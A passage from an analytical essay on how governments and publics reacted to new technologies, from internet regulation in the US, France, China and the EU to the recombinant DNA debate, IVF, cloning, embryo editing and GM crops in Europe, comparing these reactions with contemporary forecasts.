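The first American law came about a year after the network opened to commerce, but the courts struck down its indecency rules. Three federal judges in Philadelphia blocked them in June 1996, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in June 1997 in *Reno v. ACLU*. The Court held that the rules would suppress a large amount of speech that adults had a right to, and found that most websites had no practical way to check a visitor's age. Congress passed a narrower law in 1998, but the courts blocked that too, and the block became permanent in January 2009, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. Barlow had thought that governments lacked the means to enforce such laws, but in the United States the courts stopped them on constitutional grounds.

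The Court left in place another provision of the 1996 act, now known as Section 230. Under it, websites and internet providers are not legally responsible for most of what their users post, and they may remove material they object to without losing this protection. It shielded the forums, review sites and social networks that grew up over the next two decades. Barlow did not mention it in the declaration. With this provision, Congress reacted to the internet by promoting it, and the provision did more to shape the American internet than the rules that provoked Barlow.

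### Yahoo in Paris

In 2000 two French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo, an American web company, because French users could see Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, which French law forbade. Yahoo argued, much as Johnson and Post would have, that it could not know where its visitors were, so obeying France would mean imposing French law on everybody. The judge asked three experts whether this was true. They estimated that Yahoo could locate about 70% of French visitors from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked people where they were. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to block French users or pay 100,000 francs a day.

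American courts might have refused to enforce the fine, but Yahoo had a French subsidiary. In January 2001 it banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, saying that the lawsuit was not the reason. Movius argues that the case is a poor illustration of Goldsmith and Wu's thesis, because Yahoo adopted the strictest rule everywhere instead of using the location technology that was supposed to make national law workable. That is a fair point about the technology at the time, but it does not support the forecast that states would be powerless, since the French rule ended up applying more widely than the French court had asked.

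### China

On 1 February 1996, a week before Barlow's declaration, the Chinese government ordered all computer networks to send their international traffic through gateways run by the telecommunications ministry. Officials later installed filters at these few entry points. They also made Chinese companies responsible for what their users posted, and hired large numbers of people to delete messages. The filters now block Google, Facebook, YouTube, Wikipedia and many other sites.

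Johnson and Post's forecast implied that China would have to either lose its trade or try to govern the whole network. It did neither. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, became the world's largest exporter of goods in 2009 and now has more than 1.1 billion internet users. The forecast was about countries that wanted to trade, as China did, so China's filtering is evidence against it. Blocking foreign sites also helped Chinese firms, such as the search company Baidu, to grow without their strongest rivals.

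People can get past the filters. In 2006 researchers at Cambridge University said they had found a way to do it. Goldsmith told Ross he doubted such tools could do much, because if ordinary users could find them, so could the government. According to Gannon, Goldsmith and Wu thought the filters only had to put any democratic movement at a serious disadvantage, not stop all talk of democracy. Movius thinks they dismissed evasion too easily, and some evidence supports this. In November 2022 videos of protests against covid lockdowns spread faster than censors could delete them, and the government dropped most of the restrictions the next month, though by then covid was spreading too fast for the restrictions to work. Clinton's larger forecast, that political freedom would accompany economic innovation, has so far failed.

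### Europe's slow rules

The European Union passed its first data protection law in 1995, when few Europeans were online. Its replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018, 23 years after the internet opened to commerce. It requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data and lets regulators fine them up to 4% of their worldwide sales. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion. Many companies apply parts of the European rules to customers elsewhere because running two systems costs more. Goldsmith and Wu noted this effect in 2006.

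The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It requires companies to deal with reports of illegal content, explain why they remove posts and, if they are very large, assess the risks their services create. Platforms are still not liable for illegal posts they do not know about. The social network X received the first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025, partly for misleading verification badges. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the country, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor.

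American officials also used control over intermediaries. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring app stores and hosting companies in the United States to drop the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Donald Trump postponed enforcement several times, and a mostly American-owned venture took over the business in January 2026.

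### Switching it off

Johnson and Post thought that forbidding access altogether would be too costly for a trading country, but many governments now do it for short periods. In January 2011 the Egyptian government told the country's few large providers to disconnect, and most of Egypt was offline for five days during mass protests. The president resigned two weeks after the shutdown began. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, most of them local or partial. Russia has gone further and built the means to separate its whole network from the rest of the world. GZERO Media's *How To Kill The Internet* traces that project to the protests of 2011 and 2012 and the later revelations about American spying.

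A government may be able to block a service but not withstand the public reaction. Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025 because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people, already angry about corruption, protested, and police shot many of them. More than 70 people died in the unrest. The government lifted the ban within days, and the prime minister resigned.

Brazil's dispute with X in 2024 suggests that satellite internet does not revive Barlow's forecast, even though it needs no local cable. A supreme court judge ordered X to block certain accounts and, when X refused, told Brazilian providers to block X itself. Salvo's *Information Imperialism* quotes the company as saying that the judge had threatened its local lawyer with prison and frozen her bank accounts. Elon Musk, who owned X, also controlled the satellite service Starlink, which at first refused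 to block the site. But the judge had frozen Starlink's Brazilian accounts, and it complied within days. X then obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and returned after about five weeks.

### Age limits

Many sites have long set a minimum age of 13, because a 1998 American law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a younger child. Companies seldom checked ages, so children gave false birth dates.

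Australia passed a stronger rule in November 2024. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, roughly two for every Australian aged 10 to 16. The figure does not show how many children opened new accounts. Other governments followed. The lower house of the French parliament voted in January 2026 for a limit of 15, and Denmark's government had announced a similar plan in November 2025.

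Britain has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages properly since July 2025. Within days, apps that make users appear to be in another country topped Apple's British download chart. Johnson and Post had described this kind of evasion. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that also requires age checks on pornography sites. The Court distinguished this law from the one it struck down in 1997 because the Texas law targeted only material that is obscene for minors and let adults see it after proving their age.

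The length of the lag depends heavily on the starting point. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, so Australia's age limit came 19 years after wide deployment. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm online, and her family's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act of 2023. The act's protections for children took effect in July 2025, less than eight years after her death.

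### Which way the forecasts erred

| Decision | Binding from | Years after 1995 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese gateway rule | 1996 | 1 | Government order |
| US indecency law | 1996, void from 1997 | 1 | Statute |
| French order against Yahoo | 2000 | 5 | Court ruling |
| EU data protection regulation | 2018 | 23 | Statute |
| EU platform law | 2024 | 29 | Statute |
| Australian age limit | 2025 | 30 | Statute |

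Barlow, Johnson and Post, and Clinton all underestimated how much governments would react, especially authoritarian governments, which acted early and faced few courts or voters who could stop them. Russia, another of the seven countries Barlow named, now blocks Facebook and Instagram. People have found ways around the controls, as the forecasters predicted, but the forecasters were wrong to think this would make the controls useless.

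Forecasts about democracies erred in both directions. People who feared censorship in 1995 expected too much reaction in the short run, because the courts struck down the only major American attempt at it and lawmakers then did little for about two decades. Someone who concluded in 2005 that democracies would leave the internet alone would have expected too little. The early critics had feared that the state would punish people for what they wrote, but most of the rules that eventually came governed what companies did with data and how they handled complaints. Age checks come closest to what they feared, since adults may now have to prove their age to read something lawful.

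The forecasters were most accurate about copying. Twenty years after the declaration, Barlow still defended it in Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016), and the magazine thought the copyright wars were his strongest example. American courts forced the music-sharing service Napster to close in 2001, but other services replaced it, and record companies recovered much of their income only after cheap legal streaming made copying less worthwhile. Copyright law has survived, though Kelly forecast that it would end by 2044.

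## Gene splicing in the laboratory

Barlow and Clinton underestimated what governments would do about the internet. Twenty years earlier, most people who followed the American debate over gene splicing had made the opposite mistake by expecting Congress to pass a law controlling the research, which it never did.

Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms to make *recombinant DNA*. Talbot describes the basic experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. An enzyme cuts a plasmid open, and the same enzyme cuts up DNA from another cell, such as a fly, frog or human cell. When researchers mix the two, some plasmids close up again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The researchers put these plasmids into bacteria, which copy the foreign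 gene every time they divide. If the bacteria can read the gene, they make its protein, such as human insulin.

Biologists in the early 1970s could not rule out that a foreign gene would make a bacterium dangerous, even though it added less than a thousandth to the bacterium's DNA. Their usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and one group at Stanford University had planned to give it genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters.

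### A pause, a conference and a city council

Paul Berg's Stanford group dropped that experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a presidential bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known breach of this voluntary pause.

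In February 1975, about 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause in gene-splicing experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. Later in 1975, Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. On the last morning of the meeting, a large majority voted to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day.

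The NIH published its full guidelines in July 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists reached through gloves into airtight cabinets. They also required many experiments to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded, but private companies could ignore them.

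When Harvard wanted to build a high-containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, from a group of radical scientists, reports that in July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended it to seven months. Meanwhile, a board of residents who had known nothing about recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

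On 7 February 1977, the Cambridge City Council approved DNA research and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The text it passed adopted the NIH guidelines and any later amendments, so most of the city's rules would relax when NIH relaxed its own.

### What people expected

By the spring of 1977 most of the argument was about what a federal law would contain. Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) noted a near-consensus that some federal legislation would control the research, and forecast that the legislation would "likely take final shape very soon". Time's *Doomsday*, published that April, called it "impending". That summer Walter Sullivan, the science editor of The New York Times, wrote in *Legislating the Laboratories* that it was "moving toward enactment". He reported the scientists' objections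 at length, so the forecast was not confined to people who wanted a law.

The bills would have extended the NIH guidelines to everyone, including industry, and added licences, inspections and penalties. A Senate bill sponsored by Edward Kennedy went furthest. It would have created an 11-member national commission and required that six of its members had never worked in biological research. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* put the bill's fines at up to $10,000 a day. Another pair of bills would have made researchers liable for any injury their work caused, even if they had not been careless.

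Some scientists expected strict laws on gene splicing to do serious damage. Lederberg (1977), a Nobel laureate who had voted against the Asilomar statement, warned senators of a danger to scientific freedom. Others drew a parallel with the Soviet Union under Stalin, where officials had destroyed the study of genetics. Sullivan doubted the comparison because the bills would regulate safety rather than decide which scientific claims were true. These forecasts remain untested because no strict law passed.

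McGinn (1976), in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*, reported that David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted many top researchers would leave Cambridge unless the council lifted its moratorium. The chairman of Harvard's biology department said he knew of nobody who would, though one Harvard researcher, Tom Maniatis, had already moved his work to New York State. The council lifted the moratorium two months later, so the condition for Baltimore's forecast was not met. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, credits the 1976 debate with leading to the boom. The two universities would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but the ordinance did not keep them away.

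At least one experiment did go abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to England to try to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the trip to Britain's looser regulations. Gilbert himself recalled, in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, that the team needed a P4 laboratory and found one at a British germ warfare establishment. They worked there for a month and failed.

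Scientists also feared that the public would revolt, one town at a time. Singer (1977), a biologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, warned in March of the complications if local governments oversaw the research. *One city's concern*, a newspaper article of February 1977, correctly forecast that other places would soon follow Cambridge's example. Five other towns, including Princeton and Berkeley, made the NIH guidelines compulsory, and New York State and Maryland passed their own laws. But most of these places were enforcing rules that scientists had largely written, which was far from the revolt researchers had feared.

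### How the bills failed

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo from early 1978, the House subcommittee aide Zimmerman blamed the delay on many amendments about procedure and perhaps "sheer inertia". Disagreement about safety was not the main reason, since the memo described general agreement among the subcommittees, the White House and NIH that the guidelines were sound and should bind everyone.

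The hardest question was whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* in June 1978 that Harvard had lobbied hard for an override after its experience with the Cambridge council. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard withdrew its support from one House bill when an amendment weakened the override. Kennedy wanted towns to keep the right to set stricter rules. Zimmerman told Chira that the House would act soon, another forecast of a law that never passed.

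Kennedy and another senator asked the health department to apply the guidelines to everyone using an existing law on communicable diseases, but the department's lawyers thought this might exceed its powers. Industry never came under a binding national rule of the kind the bills proposed. From 1980, companies could voluntarily submit their work to NIH, and many did.

The scientific case for a law was also weakening. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a cause of epidemics. That summer 277 scientists at two conferences signed protests against the bills. NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By 1982 local committees handled most of the remaining oversight. That October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved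 human insulin made by modified bacteria, the first medicine of its kind.

Under the forecast-scoring scheme, the reaction came but was weaker than most people expected, with federal funding rules instead of a statute. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who had served on the NIH committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the rules had delayed the research by two or three years at most. The rules came before any harm, so the reaction lag cannot be measured from a first injury.

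### Four possible reasons

The simplest explanation for the lack of a law is that the research caused no known harm. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of these DNA combinations over more than ten years without any demonstrated hazard. Researchers did break the rules in early 1977, when a group at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. *Science* magazine revealed this in September, and a Senate hearing followed in November. Even this scandal did not produce a law, and the plasmid turned out to be safer than the permitted ones.

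Critics disputed how much the absence of accidents proved. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chira that NIH was weakening the guidelines without scientific criteria. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth thought the agency wanted softer standards in place before Congress could make them law. NIH denied this and said its proposals predated the bill then before Congress. The timing partly supports King, since NIH first published a plan for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after it first relaxed the guidelines. But the Falmouth meeting had already dealt with the most common host.

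Experts' control over the rules probably mattered more. The NIH director could change the guidelines without asking Congress, and researchers who broke them risked losing their grants. In 1978 NIH also gave outsiders a role by enlarging its committee to 25 members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. The threat of legislation may also have helped. Cook-Deegan argues that scientists obeyed the guidelines partly because they understood that a breach would damage public trust. If so, the widespread belief that a law was coming reduced the need for one.

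A third explanation, that patients visibly benefited, doesn't fit the dates. The bills stalled in 1977 and 1978, and the first relaxation came almost four years before the insulin went on sale. The prospect of new medicines did give legislators a reason to be careful, and the insulin itself may have helped keep opposition from returning.

People may also have lost interest because the work took place out of sight, though this could only have calmed them after their first fears had passed. In 1976 secrecy was part of what alarmed them, and Vellucci warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of a laboratory. Gene technology later met much fiercer resistance when it reached food.

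### Test-tube babies and clones

Human reproduction can be used to check these explanations, because people predicted opposition there too. In the early 1970s James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, warned Congress that transferring embryos into women would cause political and moral uproar around the world. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. In a Gallup poll the next month, about 60% of Americans approved of the technique. More than 12 million IVF children have now been born.

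Governments did react to IVF, but mostly by regulating it or withholding money from it. Britain passed a licensing law in 1990. The United States effectively stopped funding IVF research in 1980, when it let the required review board lapse. Cook-Deegan describes how the research moved to private clinics, where the government could neither control nor monitor it. IVF therefore became accepted in America in full public view, without the expert oversight that had governed gene splicing.

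IVF patients were a political force. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. The legislature gave clinics legal protection within three weeks.

Soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, Cook-Deegan wrote that it was hard to imagine an urgent clinical reason to clone a person. European countries opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998. Britain passed a ban in 2001, within weeks of a court ruling that exposed a gap in its existing law. Dozens of countries now prohibit it.

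The United States still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, although hardly any politician has defended it. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but senators could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. As with the earlier gene-splicing bills, Congress largely agreed on the main point, but a dispute about the scope of the law stopped it from passing. A forecaster who looked only at that agreement would have expected a law both times.

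### Edited embryos

*Heritable gene editing* changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child and their descendants can inherit the change. Many of the bans on it came decades before the first known birth of a gene-edited child. In 1990, when nobody could do it safely, Germany made it a crime to alter human reproductive cells for this purpose.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had simpler ways to prevent him from passing it on. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day. Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar meeting, called it a failure of self-regulation. In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced He to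 three years in prison that December for practising medicine illegally. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such work since 2003 but carried no penalty of their own. An amendment to the criminal code that took effect in March 2021, 27 months after the announcement, made implanting edited or cloned embryos punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed policies in 106 countries in 2020. Seventy-five banned starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none of the 106 explicitly allowed it. The British, German and Chinese prohibitions still stand in 2026. In the United States, Congress has used the FDA's annual budget since December 2015 to bar the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it has to renew the clause each year. Commercial interest is growing despite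 these restrictions. In 2025 American start-ups announced plans to study embryo editing, and three organisations in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

In 2015, Britain's parliament legalized one procedure that makes heritable genetic changes. It is for women who carry mutations in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell that have their own DNA and that children inherit from their mothers. Doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Cook-Deegan discussed an early version in 1997 as a warning against premature bans, because laws written to stop gene splicing in embryos could also stop a couple from having a healthy child. In 2025, doctors in Britain reported the first eight births.

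| Technique | Known harm | Patients with a clear benefit | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing in laboratories | None | None until 1982 | Funding rules, soon relaxed |
| IVF | Little | Infertile couples | Acceptance, with licensing in some countries |
| Reproductive cloning | Many deaths and defects in animals | None | Bans in dozens of countries |
| Heritable gene editing | Unintended changes in embryos | Very few | Bans in most countries with a policy |
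| Mitochondrial donation | Little so far, but few births | Women with mitochondrial disease | Legal in Britain and Australia, blocked in the United States |

Visible benefit to patients is the explanation that best fits the reproductive cases. It distinguishes IVF and mitochondrial donation from cloning and gene editing, but so does safety, and the table cannot show which of the two mattered. Whether a technology was out of public view explains little, since IVF made front pages and became accepted, while many countries banned cloning a child before anyone had credibly done it.

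Gene splicing needs a different explanation, and part of it is Cook-Deegan's contrast between types of objection. In 1976 people feared that a modified bacterium would cause disease, and laboratory tests could address that fear. Objections to embryo research concern the moral standing of embryos, which no experiment can settle, and Congress was still fighting over the issue in 1997. Such objections have outlasted the acceptance of IVF. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying leftover embryos.

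## Genetically modified crops in Europe

The argument over gene splicing that came to a head at Asilomar in 1975 was about laboratory work, and it had mostly died down by 1982. By 1992, companies were preparing to sell crops altered by the same methods. A genetically modified (GM) crop carries a gene that scientists have inserted, often from another species. Two traits have dominated sales. One lets a crop survive a weedkiller, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The other makes a crop produce a toxin from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which kills some of the insects that eat the crop.

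Forecasters were nearly right about the arrival of genetically modified crops. Some also warned that the public might reject them, but they expected the trouble in Europe to be slow reviews in a few northern countries.

### What forecasters expected

In the early 1980s, according to *A New Technological Era for American Agriculture*, people expected animal biotechnology to arrive before GM plants because scientists knew more about animal physiology. By 1990, however, the plants were ahead. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991) counted 93 approved field tests of GM plants in the United States and 62 in the European Community, 28 of them in France. It judged that GM plants were likely to be on sale "within a few years". *Overview and Summary*, the opening chapter of the agency's 1992 report on farm technology, forecast the first weedkiller-tolerant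 crops for the mid-1990s and Bt crops for the mid to late 1990s. American farmers planted both on a large scale for the first time in 1996.

Forecasts of world sales were also fairly accurate. In 1996 the trade newsletter *Agrow* forecast that the market for GM crops would reach about $5.8 billion in 2005, and the actual figure was about $5.25 billion. Farmers in North and South America bought so much of the seed that a forecast could be nearly right about world sales even if it was wrong about Europe.

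The 1991 report covered European politics. Public concern in Germany and Denmark had already led to rules that discouraged field tests, and opponents had delayed Germany's first test, of altered petunias in Cologne, by a year. But in France the agency found little public concern, and companies voluntarily notified the government of field tests. A new European directive required a company to get approval in the country where it would first sell a crop. If other countries objected, a committee of national representatives would settle the dispute. Industry officials told the agency they feared that one country could hold up a product for the whole Community by forcing long reviews.

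Forecasters also had a precedent in bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises cows' milk yield and is made by modified bacteria. In 1990 the European Community had a moratorium on it, although American regulators had found milk from treated cows safe. Some European politicians wanted companies to show that a new farm product was safe and would do no social or economic harm. The European Parliament rejected the social and economic test for veterinary products in November 1990, but the EU later banned the hormone permanently.

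The 1992 chapter contained the clearest warning, that a lack of acceptance by the American public could keep some technologies out of use even after regulators approved them. Economists at the USDA Economic Research Service likewise expected consumer acceptance to decide whether companies developed the crops and farmers adopted them. In the United States consumers had little influence, because the crops reached them unlabelled. Some in industry had wanted the food unlabelled. In 1994 the president of the seed company Asgrow told a newspaper that a label on GM food "might as well" carry a skull and crossbones.

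### From the docks to the supermarkets

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten young people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. Two weeks later the EU approved imports of weedkiller-tolerant soybeans from the American company Monsanto, whose application British officials had handled.

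The first shipments arrived that autumn. American exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones and said that separating them would cost too much. Soy was in a large share of processed food, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid GM soy. A 1997 EU law required labels on new GM foods but did not cover the soybeans and maize already approved, which a further rule added in 1998.

A GM label did not by itself drive shoppers away. Two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes in February 1996. The cans were clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them before the chains withdrew the product in 1999.

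In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. Newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein foods" for weeks in early 1999. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged Pusztai's work flawed. The frozen-food chain Iceland had already removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the other big chains followed in 1999, as did the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé.

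Monsanto misjudged public opinion even while polling it. The company spent about £1 million on advertisements in Britain in the summer of 1998. In a memo that autumn, its pollster, Stanley Greenberg, reported an "ongoing collapse of public support" and admitted that he had kept expecting opinion to stabilise. Greenpeace obtained and published the memo.

Some opponents destroyed GM crops and seed. In January 1998 farmers led by José Bové spoiled a store of GM maize seed in south-west France. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists cut down part of a GM maize trial in Norfolk, England, and a jury acquitted all 28 of them of criminal damage the following year. These raids ended some trials and made companies reluctant to start others.

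### The halt in approvals

The EU's voting rules at first favoured the crops. In 1996 almost no government apart from France's supported a proposal to approve a Bt maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy. But the member states' ministers could change the proposal only by a unanimous vote. They could not reach unanimity, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the maize in January 1997. The European Parliament condemned the decision by 407 votes to 2, and Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize. France, where the 1991 report had found so little concern, had sponsored the maize but at first refused to let farmers grow it. It later gave permission, which its highest administrative court suspended in 1998.

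The EU approved its last GM crop under the old directive in October 1998. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. The five held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The Commission could still have approved crops itself when the ministers deadlocked, as it had in 1997. But its members had resigned in March 1999 over a report on mismanagement, and neither they nor their successors wanted to do that again.

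Observers expected the EU's halt on GM crop approvals to end sooner than it did. *More than a Food Fight*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology written after the European Parliament passed a stricter approval law in February 2001, described the vote as clearing the way for approvals to resume. They resumed in May 2004, after the EU had also set up a food safety authority and required labels on any food with more than 0.9% GM content in an ingredient.

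The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In September 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had broken trade rules by causing "undue delay" in approving 24 of the 27 products in dispute, and that six countries' bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU's laws themselves broke trade rules. The EU did not appeal, and it kept those laws.

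The ruling did little for European farmers who wanted the seeds. Seven years later, the EU was still considering a Bt maize that the American company Pioneer had submitted for approval in 2001. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it, but under the weighted voting rules the opposition was too small to reject it. The Commission could have approved the maize but never did. In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation of GM crops without giving a scientific reason, and 17 countries and parts of two others opted out. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop, a maize approved in 1998, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal.

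The EU still imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, most of it GM, to feed animals, and shops do not have to label the resulting meat, milk or eggs. The reaction against GM crops nearly stopped their cultivation in Europe and kept labelled GM food off most shelves, but it did not end their use as animal feed, their largest use there.

### What the surveys could have predicted

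The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey of public opinion, first included questions about biotechnology in 1991. About half of respondents then thought it would improve their lives, but by 1999 the share had fallen to about four in ten. *Biotechnology and the European public*, an analysis of the November 1999 survey, found growing opposition to GM food but continuing support for medical and environmental uses. A forecaster using the 1991 figures would have seen a divided public but no sign that opposition would grow.

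Later results showed stronger opposition. *Surveys show similar views among Americans and Europeans toward genetically modified foods*, published by The Non-GMO Report, a trade publication with an interest in the matter, reports Eurobarometer findings that 70.9% did not want GM food and 94.6% wanted the right to choose. *European Responses to Biotechnology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites another Eurobarometer survey in which two thirds said they would not buy GM fruit even if it tasted better.

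These answers predicted the demand for labels well, since almost everyone wanted a choice. They were a poorer guide to what people would buy, as the tomato purée had shown. Some questions were also unlikely to separate supporters of the crops from opponents. Hellemans reports in *Consumer Fear Cancels European GM Research* that 86% of people in the 15 older member states and 79% in 13 mostly eastern countries agreed that GM foods should come onto the market only if proven safe.

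The surveys also could not show who would act. They measured opinion country by country, while the outcome depended on a few supermarket buyers and the combined votes of ministers in Brussels. By 2010 opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one across the EU, but the halt in approvals had ended in 2004 and imports of GM animal feed had never stopped.

### The same crops in the United States

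ISAAA (1996), an industry-backed group that promotes GM crops, reported that governments had granted 35 approvals to grow them commercially by the end of 1995, including 20 in the United States and eight in Canada. James (1998), in *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops*, estimated that the area planted with GM crops outside China grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 27.8 million in 1998. The table shows what share of each crop's land farmers planted with GM seed.

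| Year | US soybeans | US maize | EU maize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 54% | 25% | Under 1% |
| 2005 | 87% | 52% | Under 1% |
| 2010 | 93% | 86% | About 1% |

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most GM foods like other foods and not to require labels. It judged the finished product, whereas the European directive applied because of the production method. A national disclosure rule became compulsory in the US only in 2022.

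Americans were not enthusiastic about genetically modified food. In a seven-nation Pew Research Center poll, 37% of them said that scientifically altering some fruit and vegetables was good because it raised yields and helped the environment, the highest share in any of the seven countries. Most American GM maize and soy goes into animal feed, oil, sweeteners and fuel, and few shoppers ever had to decide whether to buy it.

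When large American buyers had to decide whether to accept GM crops, some refused. Monsanto began selling a GM potato in the mid-1990s with the approval of American regulators, but withdrew it in 2001 after McDonald's and the big makers of frozen chips stopped taking it. In 2004 the company shelved a GM wheat that buyers in its customers' export markets, particularly in Europe and Japan, did not want. GM papaya, which saved Hawaii's growers from a virus, is an exception to this pattern among foods that people eat directly.

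### Why Europe differed

The food crisis, the most common explanation, probably spread and hardened an opposition that already existed, and it mattered most in Britain. Opposition in Germany and Denmark had shaped the law before 1991. Austria, where 1.2 million people signed a petition against GM food in April 1997, did not find its first case of mad cow disease until 2001. The timing does support some role for the crisis. The soybeans arrived months after the British government reversed itself on beef, when officials were again telling people a new food was safe. A scandal over dioxin in Belgian chickens broke a few weeks before the declaration of June 1999.

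A second explanation is that farmers and seed companies gained from the first crops while shoppers did not. This fits Europeans' support for medical uses and the way patients' needs helped *in vitro* fertilisation win acceptance. However, American shoppers gained no more than European ones, so benefits cannot explain why the two continents reacted differently. The answers about better-tasting fruit also suggest that a benefit to shoppers would not have won over most opponents, although cheap tomato purée did win customers.

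British supermarkets responded to public unease by dropping GM ingredients. A handful of chains sold most of the country's groceries, many of them under their own names, so a few buyers could remove an ingredient from the national diet. They could do so cheaply because Brazil still banned GM soybeans and could supply ordinary ones. No chain gained much by keeping an ingredient its customers could not taste, and each risked losing customers to a rival that dropped it first. The supermarkets in effect held a veto outside government, and they acted faster than any ministry. The same thing happened to the GM potato in the United States, where regulators favoured the technology.

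The EU's decision rules explain how long the halt lasted. Five governments could block a decision without winning an argument about safety, and the Commission had reasons not to overrule them. Similar rules had produced an approval in 1997, so the rules alone did not determine the result. They favored whichever side could accept a deadlock, which after 1998 was the opponents.

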